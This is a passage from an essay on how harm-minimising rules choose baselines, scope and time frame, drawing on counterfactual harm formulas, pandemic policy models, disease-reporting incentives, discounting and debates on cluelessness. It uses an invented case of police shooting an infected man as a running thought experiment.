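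The rule also depends on somebody having already ranked the outcomes, for example by deciding that a collision is better than a fall. Hutler and colleagues think designers will need a catalogue of harms, which they call a harm ontology, that covers money, emotions and dignity as well as injuries.

### A formula for counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a formula. Suppose an act has led to outcome y. The baseline is a default act, which might have led to various outcomes y*. With a list of separate outcomes, the harm is

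harm = Σ P(y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here U measures how well off the person is, and P(y*) is the probability that the default act would have led to y*, given everything that actually happened. The sum runs over every possible y*. The maximum with zero prevents cases in which the person would have been worse off under the default from cancelling the harm in other cases. They go into a separate sum for benefit. On average, benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between the act and the default.

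In one medical example, half the people with a disease die if nobody treats them. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so half of the remaining 40% die. A harsh treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But half of the people killed by the harsh treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The mild treatment kills nobody, so its expected harm is 0. Survival rates alone can't explain why doctors prefer the mild treatment.

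Richens and colleagues build this preference into a decision by subtracting λ times the harm from an act's utility, where λ is how averse one is to causing harm. In their analysis of trial data for the drug aripiprazole, giving somewhat less than the most effective dose reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit to symptoms by only 2%.

The same method works for the infected man if we calculate the harm and benefit to each person and add them up. If the default is to leave him free, shooting him has a benefit of 1.125 lives and a harm of 0.5. Shooting him is no longer worthwhile when λ is above 1.25, because harms then count more than 2.25 times as much as benefits. A rule with a λ that high no longer minimises total harm, because it accepts extra deaths to avoid causing one.

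Richens and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of default action to the user. If a doctor fails to give a treatment that the guidelines require, the natural default is giving the treatment, so the doctor has harmed the patient. A passer-by who does nothing has not harmed the patient, because nobody expected him to treat anyone.

The user must also decide which causal routes to include. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another case with the same causal structure, Alice shoots Bob dead to stop Eve from torturing him to death. Many people think that Alice harms Bob in the robbery but not in the shooting. Richens and colleagues get both verdicts by measuring direct harm in the robbery, which ignores the effect on Eve, and total harm in the shooting, which includes it. Direct harm may be the right measure for blaming a thief, but in a pandemic it would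 leave out nearly every second-order effect, as the legal notion of proximate cause would.

### Harm as a cause of falling below a default

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead of a default act. On their definition, an act harms someone if he ends up below that level and doing it instead of some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in European countries where he can't.

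Their test for causes deals with pre-emption by letting us hold some facts fixed while we imagine the alternative. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball did not kill him, and if we hold that fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

A harm can be called strict if the alternative would not have turned out even worse. For example, a self-driving car swerves into a fence and injures Bob, its passenger, to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more. If the car could only swerve or carry on, it harmed Bob, but not strictly. Bob says the car should have alerted him, and that he could then have steered clear. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer therefore disagree about which options to compare, even though they agree about what happened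 in the crash.

Richens and colleagues object to the causal definition with the case of a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if his officer swims out to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The causal definition implies that the officer harmed him, because it lets us hold fixed that the first sniper never fired, in which case a rescue would have succeeded. But that sniper didn't fire only because nobody attempted a rescue. A police chief who forgets about hiding makes the same mistake of holding fixed behaviour that depends on the choice being judged.

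### Comparisons that go round in a circle

Comparing more than two options in pairs can give inconsistent results. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three hypothetical ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill.

| Treatment | What happens to patients |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong drugs, 1/2 recover with side effects |
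| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak drugs, 1/6 recover without side effects |

One ranking of outcomes puts death as the worst, followed by resistance to strong drugs, resistance to weak drugs, latent tuberculosis and the two kinds of recovery. At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. A hospital that switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, would help at least as many patients as it harmed with each change, but would leave most of them worse off than if it had never treated them.

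This happens because the comparison counts how many people are worse off but not by how much, and because the baseline changes at each step. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities, which always gives a consistent order. They also show that the choice of utilities can put the three treatments in any order, even if the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Keeping a single baseline would also remove the circle, since each treatment would then have one score.

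Counting the people an act harms is still useful alongside an average. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends counterfactual harm to a system's successive decisions. It measures a harm rate (the share of people whom one action leaves worse off than another would) and a harm value (their expected loss). An action that is better on average can have a high harm rate if its effects vary a lot from person to person.

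### Signs of a wrong baseline

If a verdict reverses when someone mentions another available option, the baseline was probably wrong. For example, the argument for shooting the infected man failed once he could be sent to a hospital.

A harm score of zero is also suspicious if the act would get it whatever happened to the people affected. Beckers and colleagues point out that if following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them never causes harm, even when a patient has an allergic reaction far worse than his illness. By the same reasoning, if a police force has always shot infected people, it does no harm by shooting the next one. Richens and colleagues would compare the doctor's treatment with no treatment, and one could likewise compare shooting with not shooting.

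The baseline treats too much of other people's behaviour as fixed when several people can each excuse themselves by pointing to the others, as the policeman and the firing squad could.

A baseline can also include damage that the policy itself has caused. Suppose the town's police have been shooting infected people for years, and only 40% now report themselves. If an official assumes that reporting would stay at 40% after a switch to isolation, then in a new outbreak R is 1.69 under isolation and 1.6 under shooting, so isolation appears to cause about 4,500 extra infections. It would still lead to fewer deaths, because nobody would be shot. But people are hiding because of the shootings, and if reporting returned to 80%, isolation would contain the outbreak.

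## Choosing whose harm is counted

Adding up harm requires a list of everyone whose harm goes into the total, and a weight for each of them:

total harm = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

Here h₁ is the harm to the first person or animal on the list, which is the rule's scope, and w₁ is the weight given to that harm. If every weight is 1, a broken leg counts the same no matter whose leg it is. A weight of 0 has the same effect as leaving that person or animal off the list. Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020), in *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, think it is reasonable to assume impartiality when a society chooses its pandemic policy. They mention that a moral principle could instead give more weight to people close to us, or to humans over other animals.

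### The person acted on

A health department that counted only deaths from the disease would leave out everyone the police shot. In the town, when 80% of infected people report themselves, shooting leads to 30 deaths, 27 of them caused by the police, so the department would count only 3, against 42 under isolation. If hiding cut reporting to 40%, the department would count about 19,300 deaths, against 44,600 with no controls. It might think shooting had prevented more than half the deaths, when the true total is about 45,000 with or without shooting.

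The infected man hides because he knows what the police will do to him. Some people will say that harm to him should no longer count because he endangers others, but an official who stops considering that harm will probably also fail to predict his reaction.

### Animals and people not yet born

Suppose that killing a million farmed birds would prevent ten human deaths. The two harms are equal if a bird's death has one hundred-thousandth of the weight of a person's. With a higher weight, the rule spares the birds, and with a weight of 0, it would recommend killing any number of them to prevent one human death. Hardly anyone can defend an exact weight, but a rule-writer can check whether the verdict changes within the range she finds plausible. (Farmers may also hide sick birds from officials who come to kill them.)

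Some people not yet born will exist whatever the officials do. A baby born next year could catch the disease if it is still circulating, and there seems to be no good reason to leave her out. People whose existence depends on the choice are a harder case. If the police shoot a man of 25, the children he would have had will never be born. Counting those children as victims would make his death far worse than that of a man of 70, but it would also seem to make contraception a serious harm. Most rule-writers would probably leave such people out. How many later generations to include depends partly on the time frame.

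### Deaths or years of life

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths gives more weight to people who had longer to live. Savulescu and colleagues argue that a utilitarian should count years, because what matters is how much good life a person would have had. By their figures, people killed by COVID-19 lost about 11 years of life on average, and someone aged 80 can expect to live another 9. On this view, a lockdown that mostly saves old people does less good than one that saves the same number of young people.

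The choice of whose harm to count can reverse which of two policies ranks as less harmful. In an invented example, people aged 80 have 9 years left to live and people aged 30 have 50.

| Policy | Deaths at age 80 | Deaths at age 30 | Total deaths | Years of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 × 9 + 10 × 50 = 1,310 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 × 9 + 30 × 50 = 1,770 |

Policy B leads to fewer deaths than policy A but more lost years of life. Moving from A to B saves 60 old people, who gain 540 years in total, but kills 20 more young people, who lose 1,000 years in total.

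Counting years of life instead of deaths can also change the result for the infected man. Shooting him instead of isolating him added 0.5 expected deaths and prevented about 0.11, counting only his own risk and the people he would infect directly, so under the rule he should be isolated. Suppose he is 80 and has 9 years left on average, while the people he would infect have 45. Shooting him then loses 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 years of life and saves about 0.11 × 45 = 5.1, so under the rule he should be shot. If the police announced such a rule, old people would have the strongest reason to hide.

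Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. QALYs account for illness as well as death, but they can also give a disabled person's life less weight. Savulescu and colleagues quote the civil rights office of the American health department, which objected in March 2020 to denying people care on the basis of "assessments of quality of life". A rule-writer could use QALYs to measure the harm an illness does without using them to decide whose life to save.

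### When the best policy infects more people in one group

Weights can also determine who catches the disease. In *Ethical dilemma arises from optimizing interventions for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*, Kollepara, Chisholm and colleagues (2024) looked for the restrictions that would minimise infections over a whole epidemic, assuming no vaccine and no reinfection.

They began with a population in which everyone is alike. If restrictions are too weak, more people than necessary catch the disease. If they are too strong, so few people become immune that the disease returns when the restrictions end. The best restrictions let just enough people catch it to reach herd immunity, the point at which R stays below 1 without any controls. That happens when a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune. Putting this share into the final-size equation gives the best reduction in transmission:

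c = 1 − ln R₀ ÷ (R₀ − 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In the town, where R₀ is 2.5, the best reduction is 39%. About 60% of people would then catch the disease, instead of 89% with no controls.

Kollepara and colleagues then divided the population into groups that mix at different rates. Many combinations of immune people across the groups can produce herd immunity, so the number of infections it requires is no longer fixed. They used a computer to find the combination with the lowest weighted total of infections. In an example with two groups, the best policy led to more infections in one group than doing nothing would have. When each infection in that group counted double, the best policy reduced infections in both groups.

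They also used a Dutch survey of how often people in six age groups meet. They weighted infections by the death rates of three real pandemics, so that the total measured deaths. For all three, the best policy increased infections among people aged 6 to 19. The table gives the worst ratios they found, mostly where R₀ is about 1.3.

| Weights | Extra infections per infection prevented | Extra deaths per death prevented |
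|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 0.55 | 0.0025 |
| 2009 influenza | 0.44 | 0.045 |
| 1918 influenza | 0.47 | 0.12 |

With the COVID-19 weights, the policy prevents 400 deaths for each one it adds. With the 1918 weights, it prevents about eight. When every infection has the same weight, the policy at worst adds 0.175 infections for each one it prevents, and for most values of R₀ no group does worse.

Kollepara and colleagues compare this policy with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from a larger group towards a smaller one. They think it differs from deciding who gets a vaccine first. People at the back of a vaccine queue are no more likely to catch the disease than if there were no vaccine, whereas this policy infects some people who would otherwise have escaped infection. A government that refuses to do that can still reach herd immunity by reducing transmission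 in every group, but must accept a higher total.

The results are only illustrations, because the death rates are rough and the model cannot represent a country that eliminates the disease, as New Zealand did. The model also leaves out a likely second-order effect, which is that parents may keep their children at home if they learn that officials want more children to catch the disease. Kollepara and colleagues agree that people's tendency to protect themselves could make the policy unworkable. They also worry that governments would choose to expose groups with little political power.

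### 47,000 deaths or 470,000

In *Optimising social mixing strategies achieving COVID-19 herd immunity while minimising mortality*, Ragonnet, Briffoteaux and colleagues (2020) had already modelled a similar policy for six European countries over the 15 months from October 2020. They used a computer to find how much each age group should mix to reach herd immunity within 6 or 12 months with the fewest deaths or years of life lost. The best policies severely restricted people over 50 and let most younger people mix almost normally. In *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty in a pandemic*, Cameron, Williams and colleagues (2021) report the modelled British death toll as 47,000 under such a policy, compared with 470,000 if everyone mixed as before the pandemic.

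The lower figure depends on several favourable assumptions:

- Officials could cut an age group's opportunities for contact by up to 90%. If they could manage only 80%, deaths would rise by 30% to 65%. Many older people live with younger relatives or depend on carers, so even 80% might be out of reach.
- Immunity would last. If it lasted six months on average and all restrictions ended, the next wave would have a peak of deaths more than twice as high as the first.
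- Only deaths mattered. The model left out long-term illness, and Cameron and colleagues add that more infections could produce dangerous new variants.

The tenfold difference also comes from comparing the policy with doing nothing. Ragonnet and colleagues say that restricting everyone strictly enough to push R below 1 would lead to fewer COVID-19 deaths than their own policy. Cameron and colleagues instead compare the model's prediction of about 48,000 British deaths if the age-based policy had started in October 2020 with the 84,845 deaths that had actually occurred by early April 2021. But the prediction assumes that everyone follows the policy perfectly, while the actual deaths occurred under a real government's policy. The comparison is some evidence that the real policy was poor, but much weaker evidence that a real version of the age-based policy would have been better.

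Whether the computer minimised deaths or years of life lost made little difference here, because COVID-19 mostly killed old people and protecting them reduced both totals. Minimising years lost mainly led to tighter restrictions on people in their early fifties.

### Restricting only the old

Even if the prediction were right, someone could object that the policy puts the burden on one group. A simple utilitarian rule sets no limit on such burdens. *Ethics of Selective Restriction of Liberty in a Pandemic* (Savulescu, 2023) gives the example of a young person who can remove an old person's 15% risk of dying by accepting a 10% risk herself. If both would otherwise live equally long, the rule requires her to accept the risk.

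Savulescu thinks governments may impose a burden on someone only if it is small and the benefit to others is large, as when a passer-by muddies his clothes to save a drowning child. He calls this easy rescue. Restrictions on people over 50 could meet this standard, because those people gain protection in return for the freedom they lose. Restrictions on the young might not. A person in her early twenties who caught COVID-19 had about a 0.004% chance of dying, compared with 7% for someone over 85, and she could lose schooling or work in a lockdown. Savulescu accepts that locking everyone down may well save more lives. His argument therefore depends on counting lost freedom and education as harms, and on limiting what one person must give up for others.

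He also argues that older people threaten everyone else because they are more likely to fill the hospitals. John and Curran (2021) reply to an earlier version of this argument in *Costa, cancer and coronavirus*. They say that young people harm the old much more directly, by infecting them, and that adding up harms and benefits hides the difference between a person who spreads a disease and a person who catches it. They argue that governments may restrict people who endanger others but may not force women to attend breast screening, even if screening would do more good than harm.

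John and Curran are contractualists who follow the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. On this view, an act is right only if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare the strongest complaint any one person could make against each option, instead of adding up harms. In Scanlon's example, an engineer's arm is trapped in equipment broadcasting the World Cup final, and freeing her would interrupt the match for a billion viewers. If harms were added up, enough small annoyances could outweigh the harm to her, but no single viewer has a complaint as strong as hers.

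John and Curran's approach to a pandemic starts from a strict lockdown for everyone, because anyone might infect anyone else. Each group can then ask for an exemption. Schoolchildren should get one if their complaint about missing school is stronger than anyone else's complaint about the extra risk. Missing a morning coffee is too trivial to count against a risk of death, however many people miss it.

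The number of people affected matters again when complaints are similarly strong. In one of John and Curran's examples, ending a lockdown gives a million old people a complaint of strength 0.4, and continuing it gives 500,000 possible cancer patients a complaint of strength 0.7. The totals are 400,000 and 350,000, so the lockdown should continue. Contractualists therefore still need weights, and they also have to decide which complaints are too trivial to include and how to divide people into groups. John and Curran admit that people can dispute those decisions, but think that cost-benefit analysis involves similar decisions that are hidden.

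Contractualism gives a strong reason not to shoot the infected man. He faces certain death if shot. If the police leave him free, the expected number of deaths among the people he infects directly is 1.125, which is a risk of about 1 in 89,000 for each person in the town. His complaint is therefore far stronger than anyone else's, even though shooting him would lead to fewer expected deaths. But John and Curran also hold that people may defend themselves against someone who endangers them, even when this does more harm overall. That could justify shooting him if there were no other way to stop him, as at the polar station, but the town has a hospital, which offers another way.

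### The Omicron travel bans

A government's rule for minimising harm often counts only harm to its own residents. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa. Such a ban may delay infections at home, and it appears to do little harm under a residents-only rule because most of the harm falls on people the rule doesn't count.

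South Africa's foreign ministry objected that the bans punished the country for detecting variants quickly. "Excellent science should be applauded and not punished," it said in a statement quoted by the Daily Monitor. It added that the reaction had been very different when other countries detected new variants. WHO officials warned that bans could deter countries from reporting future variants, according to The Washington Times (2021).

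Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, had modelled this problem years earlier. A country finds an outbreak and decides whether to report it. If it reports, the WHO sends medical help, which makes an epidemic less likely, but trading partners impose sanctions such as travel bans. The country reports if

S ≤ (p₀ − p₁) × y

Here S is the harm the sanctions would do to the country, measured in the same units as deaths. The chance of an epidemic is p₀ without help and p₁ with it, and y is the number of the country's own residents an epidemic would kill.

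Suppose a country that reports an outbreak will receive help that reduces the chance of an epidemic from 40% to 10%, but will also face trade sanctions. An epidemic would kill 10,000 people in the country and 40,000 abroad. Reporting would therefore save an expected 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000 lives at home and 0.3 × 50,000 = 15,000 in total. If the sanctions are as bad for the country as 5,000 deaths, a government that counts only harm to its own residents will not report. Yet reporting would reduce total expected harm, even if the sanctions also harmed the trading partners as much as another 5,000 deaths. Each government has correctly followed its rule of counting only its own residents, but the total expected harm is much greater than if the outbreak had been reported.

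The trading partners cannot solve this by promising to be lenient, because the reporting country can foresee that severe sanctions will be in their interest once they know about the outbreak. A country that expects to conceal an outbreak also has less reason to look for one. Peru's experience suggests that the penalty for reporting can be large. After it reported cholera in 1991, it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

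Sanctions do not always discourage reporting. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011) point out in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* that a country already facing sanctions over a suspected outbreak has less to lose by confirming it. Better tests can even make reporting less attractive, because other countries react more strongly to a result they trust.

Some evidence suggests that governments respond to these incentives. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined meningitis reports from 54 African countries. In 1988, after an outbreak during the pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to have an expensive vaccine, and governments may have feared that reporting cases would draw attention to their own pilgrims. Over the next seven years, about 5% of the countries stopped reporting cases each year. Reporting fell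 most where meningitis had been less common, which made a report of no cases easier to believe. After 1996, countries that reported outbreaks could get subsidised vaccines, and about 6% more of the countries reported each year.

The evidence for the reward is stronger than the evidence for the penalty. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports as a comparison, the fall after 1988 became smaller and less certain, while the later rise remained. The vaccine scheme also came with better reporting methods, though these probably don't explain the whole rise. The study cannot prove what caused either change.

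A residents-only rule can still count some of these effects. If South Africa reports the next variant later, more residents of the countries that banned its flights may die. But each ban is only a small part of the total penalty for reporting, so lifting one ban does little to encourage reporting. Governments would need to act together, or count harm to people abroad. They could also keep their bans and offset the penalty by sending vaccines or money to the country that reported.

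## Choosing the time frame

A rule's time frame is the period over which it counts consequences. In an invented example, a health department gives the police a list of everyone who has tested positive for an infection, so that they can enforce quarantine. This saves 40 lives in the first year. But people begin to avoid tests, and from the third year on, 5 more people die each year because doctors find their infections too late.

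| Count ends after | Deaths prevented | Deaths added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 | 0 | 40 fewer deaths |
| 4 years | 40 | 10 | 30 fewer deaths |
| 10 years | 40 | 40 | No difference |
| 30 years | 40 | 140 | 100 more deaths |

A short time frame favours acts that help at once and do harm later, and counts against acts whose harms come first. An official who counts only to the end of a four-year term, for example, will correctly calculate that sharing the list saves 30 lives in that period. A vaccination campaign that causes sore arms this month and prevents an epidemic next winter looks purely harmful if the count ends this month.

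A long time frame avoids these mistakes but brings in effects that nobody can estimate, such as how shooting one man would affect the town's politics in fifty years. The chain of infection can be estimated because epidemiologists have a formula for its length, and following the whole chain instead of only the next infections reversed the verdict on the shooting.

### Discounting later deaths

Instead of ending the count on a fixed date, a rule can give harms less weight the later they happen. Economists call this discounting. At a discount rate of r a year, a harm that happens t years from now has a weight of

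1 ÷ (1 + r)^t

At 3% a year, for example, 1,000 deaths fifty years away count as 1,000 ÷ 1.03^50, or about 228.

| Discount rate | 1,000 deaths in 50 years count as | 1,000 deaths in 200 years count as |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 228 | 3 |
| 1.4% | 499 | 62 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Officials may have to choose between preventing 300 deaths this year and preventing 1,000 deaths fifty years from now. If they discount future deaths at 3% a year, they should prevent the 300, but at 1.4% they should prevent the 1,000. The discount rate hardly matters in the town, because the deaths there happen within months. At 3%, a death six months from now counts as 0.985 of a death today.

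Discounting money makes sense because people can invest it, which they can't do with lives. If investments earn 3% a year after inflation, $228 set aside today will pay for $1,000 of damage in fifty years.

Later harms are also less certain, but expected harm already accounts for that. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds a cure, the chance of still having no cure after fifty years is 0.99^50, or 0.605, so the 1,000 deaths become 605 expected deaths. Discounting them again for uncertainty would count the same uncertainty twice.

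People still disagree about whether a death matters less just because it happens later. In one argument for discounting later deaths, a health department can either save 10 lives this year for $1 million or invest the money at 3% and save 10.3 lives next year, assuming that saving a life costs no more by then. If later lives count in full, the department should wait. The same reasoning applies every year, so the department never saves anybody. Discounting lives at 3% removes the reason to wait. But the department could also avoid waiting forever by comparing whole plans, since a plan of always waiting saves no one.

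Another argument is that people may care more about those close to them in time, just as parents care more about their own children. That might justify giving our grandchildren more weight than their grandchildren, but not discounting by a fixed percentage every year. At 3% a year, one death today counts for as much as 2.6 million deaths five hundred years from now.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting of this kind is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) quotes him with approval and adds that discounting is a poor way to deal with ignorance, because we can know less about an earlier effect than about a later one. For example, an engineer may be able to estimate how much radiation a waste store will leak in 300 years but have no idea who will win the next election.

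The case against discounting deaths seems stronger, since a rule-writer can discount money and allow for uncertainty separately. But if the discount rate for deaths is zero, a death a thousand years from now counts as much as a death today, so the size of such distant effects matters a great deal.

### Do effects fade?

The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that, after enough time, an act's effects seem to survive only as "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". If so, any two options differ mainly in their early effects, and a rule can safely ignore the rest. Moore mostly argued that something like this had to be true if anyone was to judge right and wrong. J. J. C. Smart was more confident, and compared remote effects to the furthest ripples on a pond.

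Hilary Greaves quotes both of them in *Cluelessness* (2016) and argues that they are mistaken. Suppose you stop on your way home to help an old lady across the road. This changes the timing of the rest of both your journeys, and you slightly delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child and its descendants do is partly a result of your stopping.

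Some of those effects will be deaths. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) cites figures showing that the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and that about 3 in every 1,000 accidents are fatal. Every hundred motorists born because of an action will therefore have about one fatal accident between them. The hundred people who would otherwise have been born would also have had about one, but it would probably have killed somebody else.

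The good and bad effects do not cancel out either. Greaves points to the mathematics of random walks, in which each step is equally likely to go either way. If 10,000 unforeseeable effects each save or end one life with equal probability, the numbers of lives saved and lost will differ by about 80 on average. The expected gap grows with the square root of the number of effects. Over the centuries, the later effects of helping the old lady will therefore almost certainly add up to much more good or harm than the help itself did.

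### Lenman's objection and two kinds of cluelessness

In 2000, James Lenman used this point to argue against consequentialism. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument. Acts that affect who is born plausibly tend to have enormous effects that nobody can trace. Many important acts affect who is born, and a great many trivial ones help bring such acts about. The consequences we can foresee are therefore only "a drop in the ocean". If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we have no idea which acts are right.

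An EA Forum essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies that we have to settle what matters before asking whether we can reliably track it. Consequences that nobody can see may still matter. This argument defends consequentialism as a theory, but it doesn't help an official who has to choose.

Greaves's reply is more useful to the official, because it concerns expected consequences. Helping the old lady might somehow lead to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that walking past her would. When we calculate expected harm, these possibilities cancel exactly, although the actual effects won't, and only the foreseeable benefit of helping is left. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

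Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which requires us to give possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can lead to contradictions. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf and that its cover is a single colour. The probability that it is red seems to be 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if you list ten colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that some restricted version must be true, since we rely on it when we judge the results of medical trials, and that the two stories about the dictator are clearly a suitable case for it.

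Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. It arises when there are reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one option will be systematically better, other reasons to think they will be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving people insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent children from dying of malaria. More surviving children may mean a larger population, at least for a time. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and they don't cancel out because they aren't symmetrical. The effects of a larger population could also outweigh the benefit to the children themselves.

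*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects Greaves's distinction and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. Even if the boundary is blurred, a rule-writer should treat the clear cases on either side of it differently. She can leave the dictator out of the sum because he doesn't affect the result, but leaving out population growth could change it.

### The Paralysis Argument

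MacAskill and Mogensen argue that unforeseeable effects are an even bigger problem for people who reject consequentialism because they think it is especially wrong to do harm. Their argument has these premises:

1. Almost anything a person does will harm some people and benefit others in ways nobody can foresee. In total, these effects matter more than the foreseeable ones.
2. We have no more reason to expect such harms if we act than if we sit still. But if we act, we will have done the harm, and if we sit still, we will only have allowed it.
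3. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it.
4. The reasons against doing harm are also stronger than the reasons for doing an equal amount of good.
5. The reasons for doing good are not much stronger, if at all, than the reasons for letting good happen. If you could use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five, you should let the five be saved.
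6. When we don't know what will happen, we should weigh each possible outcome by its probability.

If a rule counts unforeseen deaths and gives double weight to the deaths we cause, it implies that we should do as little as possible, and that even driving to the shops for milk would be wrong. Suppose that acting and sitting still each have a 50% chance of leading to one unforeseen death and a 50% chance of saving one life. Acting scores 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, because we cause the death, while sitting still scores 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.

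MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd and shows that something is wrong with the usual constraints on doing harm. The argument doesn't apply to a plain harm-minimising rule, because that rule gives acting and sitting still the same score. A rule that gives extra weight to harms the agent causes, as Richens and colleagues' rule does through λ, would need a way to leave out unforeseeable harms.

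A natural reply, based on Lenman's view, is that constraints on doing harm concern only harm that a conscientious person could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foresee" means. If it means being certain of the harm, the constraints permit reckless driving. If it means that the probability of harm is above some fixed threshold, the constraints permit pressing a button whose chance of killing a million people is just below the threshold, as long as they permit the same chance of killing one person. The threshold could be lower for larger harms, but that amounts to weighing harm by probability, which is premise 6.

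Another definition might work better. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if we have clear overall reason to think that one option makes it more likely than another does, even if it remains very unlikely. Pressing the button clearly makes deaths more likely. As far as anyone can tell, driving to the shops doesn't make any unforeseen death more likely than staying at home does.

MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a similar reply, that driving is permissible because it leaves nobody worse off in expectation. Their counterexample is an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. The ambulance may make everyone in the community safer on average, but using it still seems wrong. However, the community knows exactly how the ambulance would kill someone, whereas the driver knows of no way that buying milk would. A person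 could therefore forbid the ambulance and allow the trip.

A less promising reply, which the legal notion of proximate cause might suggest, is that we aren't responsible for harm that results from other people's choices. MacAskill and Mogensen give the example of a trader who sells weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them on civilians. Most people think this is wrong even if a competitor would otherwise make the sale.

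MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is to act for the sake of the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk that an engineered pandemic wipes out humanity. The intended benefits could then be as large as the unforeseen harms. But this justifies only acts done for that purpose, so people would have to devote their whole lives to it.

### Acting when some consequences have not occurred to anyone

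In 2025 and 2026, much of the debate was about unawareness, which means that many possible consequences have occurred to us only vaguely or not at all. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people who care about every consequence, however remote, cannot say which of two options is better overall. This doesn't mean the options are equally good, because then a small extra benefit to one of them would settle the choice.

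Kollin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two donations. One pays for bednets, which are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die, and the other grants a sick child's wish, which is worth 1. Future people gain 50 if the world's resources last and lose 100 if they run out. After the wish donation, the chance of running out is 30%, so its expected value is 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6. Bednets might increase the population, so the chance of running out after the bednet donation could be anything from 30% to 80%, which puts its expected value between 15 and −60. Bednets are the better choice only if that chance is below 36%, and the evidence doesn't favour any one figure.

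In a comment on Tremlett and Aldred's *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026), which invited essays responding to DiGiovanni, a user called Arepo proposed counting unknown effects as zero. DiGiovanni answers that learning of one new consequence should change what we expect of those we still don't know about, so we have no reason to assume that they balance exactly. Arepo replied that we can revise our estimates when we learn something. Most people decide this way in practice, but that doesn't show that zero was the right estimate beforehand. The competition received 76 essays, according to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, had not significantly changed their minds and did not award the largest prize.

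Kollin and colleagues suggest bracketing, which means setting aside the effects we are clueless about. In the simpler version, we leave out each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, and decide based on everyone else. Leaving out future people makes the bednets better by 10 to 1.

This can go wrong when two people's outcomes depend on the same event. Suppose option A gives Ann 1, and gives 10 to either Bob or Carol, depending on an event of unknown probability. Option B gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Carol would get nothing under A. It is unclear which option is better for Bob or for Carol, so we would leave them both out and choose A for Ann's sake. But B produces a total of 20 whatever happens, compared with only 11 for A.

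Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here the largest such group is all three people, so this version selects B. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the simpler version.

Bracketing usually favours acts with near-term benefits. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, thinks that people trying to do near-term good can reduce complex cluelessness, while serious attempts to shape the distant future are prone to backfire. Kollin and colleagues mention his example that research on new pathogens could help prevent pandemics but also help someone make a biological weapon.

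### When to stop

A rule-writer can extend the time frame as long as she knows the direction and rough size of the effects this adds. She should test each kind of effect separately instead of choosing one final date, since some late effects are easier to predict than some early ones. The table applies this test to the effects of shooting infected people, compared with isolating them.

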